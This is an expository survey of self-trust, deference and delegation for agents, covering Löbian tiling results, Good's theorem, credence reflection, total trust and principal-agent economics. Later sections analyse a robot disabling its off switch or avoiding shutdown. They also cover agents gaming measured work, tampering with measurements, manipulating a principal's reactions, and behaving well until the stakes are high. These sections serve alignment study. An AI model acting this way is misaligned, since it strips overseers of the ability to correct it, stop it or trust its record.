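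A simple trick shows why it is weak. Suppose a program checks whether $x$ codes a proof of 0 = 1. If $x$ doesn't, the program writes out the check as a proof that it doesn't. If $x$ does, the program uses the contradiction to prove that it doesn't, since anything follows from a contradiction. Arithmetic can prove that this program always succeeds, and the trick would also work for an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes the trick by requiring the program to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. This takes an informal judgement, as Artemov concedes, but so does preferring the usual consistency sentence to contrived alternatives that arithmetic can prove.

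The successor problem remains whoever is right about consistency. Grobner extends Artemov's method to ZF and many stronger systems, and points out that it never yields $\Box A \to A$. For any particular $t$, arithmetic does prove that if $t$ is a proof of $A$, then $A$, and Artemov relies on this weaker principle. It lets an agent accept a successor's proof after seeing it, but the agent has to decide whether to build the successor before any of those proofs exist.

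The method also has an upper limit. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, finds that Peano arithmetic can prove the consistency, in Artemov's sense, of some slightly stronger systems, but not of any system that includes Peano arithmetic plus the usual sentence stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### Warranted assertion

Weaver changes what the agent has to establish by adding a predicate for assertibility, written here as $\text{Ass}$, to the agent's language. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. If $A$ holds, then so does $\text{Ass}(A)$, but the system doesn't assume that $\text{Ass}(A)$ always implies $A$, because that would mean vouching for every justification, including any that rely on that same assumption. The logic also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

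These restrictions avoid the liar paradox. Let $L$ be the sentence "$L$ is not assertible". If $L$ holds, then it is assertible, which contradicts $L$. So $L$ is false. To get a contradiction, we would also have to show that $L$ isn't assertible, and that requires one of the assumptions Weaver leaves out.

The resulting system proves that everything it proves is assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is assertible. Weaver then lets the agent treat $\text{Ass}(A)$ as permission for whatever $A$ would permit. The agent can then act when its assistant reports a proof of $A$, because a provable statement is assertible.

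A simpler rule, under which the machine may also act on "$A$ is provable", would handle that case but not some others. Suppose the machine proves "$A$ is true or $A$ is provable" but proves neither alternative on its own. The simpler rule then doesn't let it act. In Weaver's system both alternatives imply $\text{Ass}(A)$, so the machine can act.

This is enough for an assistant that only reports theorems. A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, because the agent has to approve all its future judgements at once. Suppose each agent acts only when it can prove that, if it does, "the goal will be achieved" is assertible. Then the most it can prove about building a successor is that it is assertible that "the goal will be achieved" is assertible. This has two layers of assertibility, and the agent's rule allows only one. To approve a successor whose rule allows one layer, an agent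 needs a rule that allows two, and its own predecessor needs a rule that allows three. If the number of layers is an ordinary number, the layers eventually run out, as the weaker systems did, because each successor has one fewer.

Weaver's solution allows agent $i$ a number $\kappa_i$ of layers, with the axioms

$$\kappa_1=\kappa_2+1,\quad \kappa_2=\kappa_3+1,\quad \kappa_3=\kappa_4+1,\;\dots$$

No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, because they would have to decrease forever. But ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set of them, so the axioms don't lead to a contradiction. Every agent uses the same proof system and can approve the next agent. Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as some unspecified, very large number, though an engineer might reasonably ask what the assurance is worth if nobody can say how many layers it has. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two earlier constructions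 of endless chains in which no agent's system falls below a fixed strength, and Weaver finds the same "nonstandard flavor" in those. He doubts the problem has an ordinary solution as posed.

### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) tests another approach on a toy problem. A program has to answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants it to take the chocolate, and wants every chain of accepted successors to keep taking it.

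Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts a program $Y$ if it can prove that $Y$ is good. This design rejects a copy of itself, because to prove that the copy is good, it would have to prove that every provably good program is good. If $Y$ refuses the chocolate, this means proving that no proof of $Y$'s goodness exists, and therefore that the proof system is consistent.

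Payor changes the definition. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. The design accepts $Y$ exactly when it finds a proof that $Y$ is good. To approve its own copy, it therefore only has to show that

$$\Box\,\text{good}(Y)\to\Box\,\text{good}(Y)\quad\text{for every }Y,$$

which is trivial. The new design also accepts every successor that the old one would have accepted.

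The agent can prove that its successors will always come with proofs, but it can't prove that the whole chain will take the chocolate. A designer who believes that the proof system proves only truths can conclude from outside the system that the chain will. The approach therefore relies on the designer's trust in the proof system instead of the agent's, which may be acceptable if the designer has good grounds for that trust.

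Payor credits the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier and calls the solution brittle. It fails for a program that accepts $Y$ when it finds a proof that $Y$ can be proved good. Approving that program would require $\Box\Box\,\text{good}(Y)\to\Box\,\text{good}(Y)$ for every $Y$, which is again a reflection principle. Yet people who trusted the proof system would have no reason to reject such a successor. A commenter on the post worried that programs with slightly different versions of the self-referring definition might reject one another, but then realised that Löb's theorem makes all the versions provably equivalent.

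### Evidence instead of proof

There are good reasons to think the obstacle is more a problem with demanding proof than a reason to distrust successors. People trust colleagues, doctors and bridges without proofs, and mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic although it can't prove its own consistency. Nobody could prove much about how a successor will act in the physical world, because hardware fails and a proof is only as reliable as its premises about the surroundings. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong also pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities.

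But trusting a long chain of successors requires very strong evidence. If each replacement independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that a thousand replacements all go well is only about 37%. Another commenter on Payor's post suggested making the permitted risk shrink with each generation. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every time, the total risk stays below 1 in 500 however long the chain is. But by the eleventh generation the permitted risk is about 1 in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that a successor meets that limit, from testing alone, would take about three million independent tests without a failure, in conditions like those the successor will face.

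Tests may also measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, and found a mismatch between how well an agent scores on programming tasks and how much it can go on to improve itself. Good performance now therefore may not predict the capabilities of later generations, and it is even weaker evidence that they will be safe.

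An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't automatically trust itself either. Demski and colleagues consider an agent that uses updateless decision theory to choose its whole policy in advance, and they assume that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision at once and never has to trust a later one. For an agent that chooses one act at a time, their first proof requires that the agent already believe its own decisions are good, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

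Payor's reply to the commenter raises the same difficulty, that an agent relying on probabilities needs some reason to trust them on the safety questions that matter. A designer can still prove that a successor follows a given procedure and rely on evidence that the procedure works. The agent then never has to prove reflection for its own system, but it does have to judge when another agent's conclusions deserve more weight than its own.

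## When should an agent let a better-informed one decide for it?

An agent that gathers evidence before acting leaves the decision to its later, better-informed self. This is the simplest case of deference, because the two selves want the same things and differ only in what they know.

### Free evidence

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Suppose one of two boxes contains $10, and a free test points to the right box 80% of the time. Choosing at once is worth $5 on average, and choosing after the test is worth $8. In general, let $U(a\mid e)$ be the expected utility of act $a$ given evidence $e$. Then

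$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,U(a\mid e).$$

The left side is the value of looking first, which lets the agent pick a different act for each result. The right side is the value of picking one act in advance. An agent that has looked can still pick that act whatever the result, so looking can't make it worse off. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points out that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931, as Frank Ramsey had in an unpublished note.

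In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that the proof assumes looking won't change anything that matters. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that he has kept it dry, because the test uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' law and then choose the best act. A prisoner shouldn't look if he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees. An embedded agent can rarely be certain how it will reason later. The proof also assumes that using evidence takes no time or computation, which is rarely true once thinking is counted.

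Predictors create more exceptions. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has allowed for this. An evidential decision theorist refuses to look, because it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, and agents that do so usually find the opaque box empty. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a case that affects causal decision theorists too. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put a dollar in that one. Someone offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90% sure it is right. If you read the note, you will follow it and can expect 90 cents, rather than the whole dollar you could expect without reading it.

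### Trusting a later self

Skyrms also showed that Good's theorem doesn't depend on the agent being able to say what it might learn. The agent might simply be about to think for a while. It only has to regard the coming change in its credences as learning, which means obeying a form of credence reflection. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this rule in 1984:

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=r\bigr)=r.$$

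It follows that an agent's credence now should equal the average of the credences it might have later. If it thinks it is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.3, it should now be at 0.6. Van Fraassen argued that a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against anyone who breaks the rule by offering some bets now and others later.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses several cases where the rule gives bad advice. Suppose you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms. You shouldn't be 99% sure of it now. Or suppose you are eating spaghetti, and know that you will later forget what you ate and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. You shouldn't now lower your credence that you are eating spaghetti to 0.1.

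Briggs concludes that the rule binds only an agent that is certain it will update by Bayes' law on true evidence. Any other agent should correct for the mistakes it expects to make:

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=r\bigr)=r-D_r,$$

where $D_r$ is the amount by which it expects a later credence of $r$ to exceed what its evidence supports. For example, a magician will tell you how a fair coin landed, and will convince you completely. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If you learn now that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 0.95, so $D_1$ is 0.05. The formula follows from the laws of probability, but the agent has to estimate $D_r$ for itself.

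An agent that breaks credence reflection is open to a Dutch book, meaning that it is sure to lose on the bets its own credences lead it to accept. But the same bets would make money in some possible situations where its credences were different, so Briggs takes the loss as a sign of self-doubt, not incoherence. Self-doubt is an agent's suspicion that its own credences are or will be incoherent. It is reasonable if someone can edit the agent's memory or if its hardware is unreliable.

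### Experts who doubt themselves

The same rule can apply to any expert, with the expert's credences in place of the agent's later ones. We can state it for one proposition at a time or for all of the expert's credences together. Gallow proves in *Local and Global Deference* that these two versions differ only if some of the possible situations form a cycle, where the expert in each situation divides its credence equally between that situation and the next. Including an irrelevant coin toss in the description of each situation removes the difference.

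A more serious problem arises when the expert is unsure of its own reliability. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to medicine. If a patient is infected, the expert's credence in infection is 0.9, and if not, it is 0.2. Your own credence starts at 0.5. If you learn that the expert's credence is 0.9, you can infer that the patient is infected, so your credence should be 1, not 0.9. The expert can't make this inference because it isn't sure what its own credence is. Credence reflection therefore fails, even though the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases and you would gladly let it choose the treatment.

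Some philosophers have proposed adopting the credences that the expert would have if it learned what its own credences were. Dorst and colleagues object that this allows deference to an expert that is always wrong. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives the true one a credence of 0.2. If it learned its own credences, it could work out which possibility is true, so the proposal allows you to defer to it. But if you let it place an even-odds bet for you, it would always pick the losing side.

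### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. Let $X$ be any quantity, such as the profit from an investment, and let $\hat X$ be the expert's estimate of it. You totally trust the expert if, for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[X\mid \hat X\ge t\bigr]\;\ge\;t.$$

In other words, on learning that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, you would also expect at least $t$. Dorst and colleagues proved that, with finitely many possible situations, the following conditions are equivalent:

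- you totally trust the expert;
- in every decision problem, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert choose, using your utilities, as by choosing any option yourself;
- you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

A measure of accuracy counts as reasonable if every agent expects its own estimate to score better than any other particular number. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a simpler proof of the link between trust and accuracy. The proof measures the accuracy of a set of credences by the good gambles an agent with those credences would reject and the bad ones it would accept.

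Trust is necessary for handing over every decision. Suppose that if you learned the expert's estimate of $X$ was at least 5, you would expect $X$ to be worth only 4. If the expert chooses for you between $X$ and a fixed payment just under 5, it will take $X$ in exactly the cases where you would expect the payment to be better.

Trusting an expert's probabilities isn't enough to justify letting it decide for you. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, the expert's probabilities, including conditional ones, pass the test for trust on every proposition. There are three possible situations, to which you give credences 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A gamble pays 29 in the first, and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert would accept it in all three, so you expect to lose 0.26 if you let the expert decide.

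Total trust allows an expert to be unsure of its own credences, but it requires that whenever the expert is certain of something, it is also certain that it is certain. Cieśliński and colleagues' system could not include this principle as an axiom.

### An overconfident adviser

Most experts deserve trust only on some questions. For decisions that depend only on those questions, total trust is weaker than credence reflection even if the expert knows its own credences perfectly. Another example from Dorst and colleagues can be recast as a weather forecast. An adviser is certain of rain on a quarter of days and certain of no rain on another quarter, and it is right on all of those days. On the remaining days it gives rain a 60% chance, but rain falls on only half of them. You know all this but haven't heard today's forecast, so your credence in rain is 0.5.

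Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 55 cents. Left to yourself, you would decline it. The adviser buys the ticket when it is certain of rain, which gains 45 cents on a quarter of days, and also when it says 60%, which loses 5 cents on average on half of days. Letting it decide is worth 8.75 cents on average. Whatever the ticket price, you would not expect to do better by deciding without the forecast. If you could hear the forecast before deciding, you would buy only when the adviser was certain of rain, and gain 11.25 cents on average.

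The adviser can only be so overconfident before it loses total trust. It rains on two-thirds of the days when the adviser says 60% or more. If the adviser said 70% instead of 60% on the uncertain days, it would fail the test for total trust. It would buy tickets at 68 cents, and you would lose about a cent on average.

This kind of trust suits an embedded agent better than trust based on proof, because the agent needs only credences about how the expert's estimates relate to the truth.

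### Leaving the off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot wants whatever the human in charge wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to the human, and the human knows which. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the plan is worth 0.5 on average. If it leaves the switch working, the human stops the bad plan, so the −2 becomes 0 and the average rises to 1.5. This is Good's theorem again, with the human's choice as the free evidence.

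If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, leaving the switch alone is worth $1.5-2.5\varepsilon$, so the robot should go ahead by itself if $\varepsilon$ is greater than 0.4. A robot that was certain its plan was good would have nothing to learn from the human, so it would disable the switch if there were any chance of a human mistake.

The robot may also know things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the robot should then sometimes avoid being switched off, even if the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the robot defer less often.

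### When goals differ

In economics, a principal is someone who hands over a decision, and an agent is the one who makes it. In his 1977 thesis, Bengt Holmström asked which acts a principal should permit if it can't pay the agent to behave differently.

Suppose the right budget for a project, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million dollars. An engineer knows $\theta$, but her manager doesn't. If the budget is $a$, the manager's loss is $(a-\theta)^2$ and the engineer's is $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so she always wants $b$ more than the right amount. Given a free hand, she picks $\theta+b$, and the manager loses $b^2$. If the manager sets a cap $c$, she picks $\theta+b$ when the cap allows it and $c$ otherwise. The manager's average loss is then

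$$\int_0^{c-b}b^2\,d\theta+\int_{c-b}^1(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta \;=\; b^2(c-b)+\frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $b^2-(1-c)^2$, so the best cap is $c=1-b$. The engineer then reaches the cap whenever $\theta$ is above $1-2b$, and in those cases the right budget averages $1-b$, which equals the cap. If $b$ is 1/2 or more, the manager does best to fix the budget at 1/2. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that in this setting no set of permitted budgets does better than a cap.

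In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the case where the engineer only gives advice and the manager sets the budget. Such advice is now known as cheap talk, because sending a message doesn't itself affect either one's payoff. If the manager believed exact figures, the engineer would overstate them, so she can communicate only roughly. With $b=0.1$, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the manager responds with budgets of 0.15 and 0.65. If the right budget is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two budgets, so she is indifferent between the messages.

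| Arrangement, with $b=0.1$ | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|
| Manager decides without advice | 0.083 |
| Engineer advises, manager decides | 0.031 |
| Engineer decides freely | 0.010 |
| Engineer decides, up to a cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 |

Wouter Dessein proved in 2002 that in this setting, letting the engineer decide beats cheap talk whenever her bias is small enough for her messages to convey anything. But the manager must not change her decision. Once the engineer picks 0.5, the manager can infer that the right budget is 0.4 and will want to cut it to that. If the engineer expects the cut, her choice becomes just another message. If the manager were a program, it could avoid this problem by letting the engineer read its code and see that it won't cut the budget.

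### Real authority and measured work

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually approve it if the proposer's interests are close enough to her own. She could study each proposal and overrule more of them, but her staff would have less reason to look for good ones. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that support managers' decisions. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if a manager still approves each decision.

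Principals often try to bring an agent's goals closer to their own by paying for results. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how this can go wrong when the principal can measure only part of the work. Suppose a teacher is happy to work eight hours a day for a fixed salary, and doesn't mind how she divides that time between test preparation and encouraging curiosity. Even a tiny bonus for test scores will lead her to spend all eight hours on test preparation. If both kinds of work are essential, the school does better to pay no bonus. An agent could face the same problem with its own parts if it rewarded one of them for pursuing an easily measured subgoal.

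### The optimizer's curse

A principal can also be disappointed even when the analyst shares its goals, as James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and an honest analyst's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages $3/(2\sqrt\pi)$, or about 0.85, so a principal who trusts it will be disappointed by that much on average. With 1,000 such options, the highest estimate would average about 3.2.

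The analyst's raw estimates fail the test for total trust, because you should expect these options to be worth 0 even when the estimate is 1 or more. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior. If the options' true values varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors, the analyst should halve every estimate. The highest corrected estimate would then be right on average. This depends on an accurate prior, which an embedded agent may lack.

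The optimizer's curse is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. Selecting the highest score also selects for lucky errors, as with the three options. A measure may track the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. It may correlate with the goal without affecting it. Or another agent that knows someone relies on the measure may manipulate it. An accurate prior about the size of the errors corrects only the first of these problems.

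### Delegating to AI systems

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of total trust to systems whose goals may differ from the user's. Suppose the system is certain of its own beliefs and values, and the range of possible acts is rich enough. Herrmann and colleagues proved that you should then hand over every decision only if the system shares every preference between acts that you would have after learning its beliefs and values.

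The requirement is much weaker for a narrow range of decisions. In one example, a system's credence in rain is 0.6 when it is going to rain and 0.4 when it isn't, and your own credence is 0.5. You should let it handle any single bet on rain. But if you learned its credence was 0.6, you would be certain of rain and would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, which the system would refuse to buy at that price.

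A system may also have greater reach, meaning it can find opportunities its user can't. Alice is equally likely to come across any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She opens the first two and leaves the third, so she expects about 0.67 each time. Bob has the same beliefs but can also find two boxes worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9. Alice should let him act for her even if he charges her 1 each time. But greater reach can make delegation worse if it exposes the system to dangerous choices the user would never have faced.

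Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides maximise expected utility, but acknowledge that real AI systems may not. Users also need credences about a system's accuracy, values and reach. They can learn some of this by trial and error, but less as the stakes rise.

### When the agent can outthink the principal

Holmström's result assumes that the manager knows the engineer's bias and every action she could take. If the engineer thinks of an action the manager never imagined, such as charging half the project to another department, the cap no longer limits what she spends, and the proof that a cap is best doesn't apply.

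Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium fails for a different reason. It assumes that the manager interprets each message correctly. If the adviser could predict the manager's reactions better than the manager could predict the adviser's, it might choose its messages purely for their effect. The manager might then do worse than if it ignored the advice and set the budget at 1/2, which would limit the average loss to 1/12.

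Contracts that pay for results assume the agent can't tamper with the measurements or with whatever enforces the contract. This is true of a dualistic agent, but an embedded agent may be able to tamper with both because they are part of its environment.

The warnings in this literature apply to more capable agents better than its solutions do. Real authority shifts further towards an agent that understands much more than its principal. A more inventive agent will find more ways to raise a measure without doing the work it is meant to track. The optimizer's curse gets worse if the agent searches through more options without correcting its estimates.

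The theorem about total trust doesn't require you to be as clever as the expert, but you need some basis for your credences about the expert, usually its record. An agent that knows you are judging it by its record can behave well until the stakes are high enough. If a trustworthy agent and an untrustworthy one would produce the same record, by Bayes' law the record gives you no evidence about which one you are dealing with.
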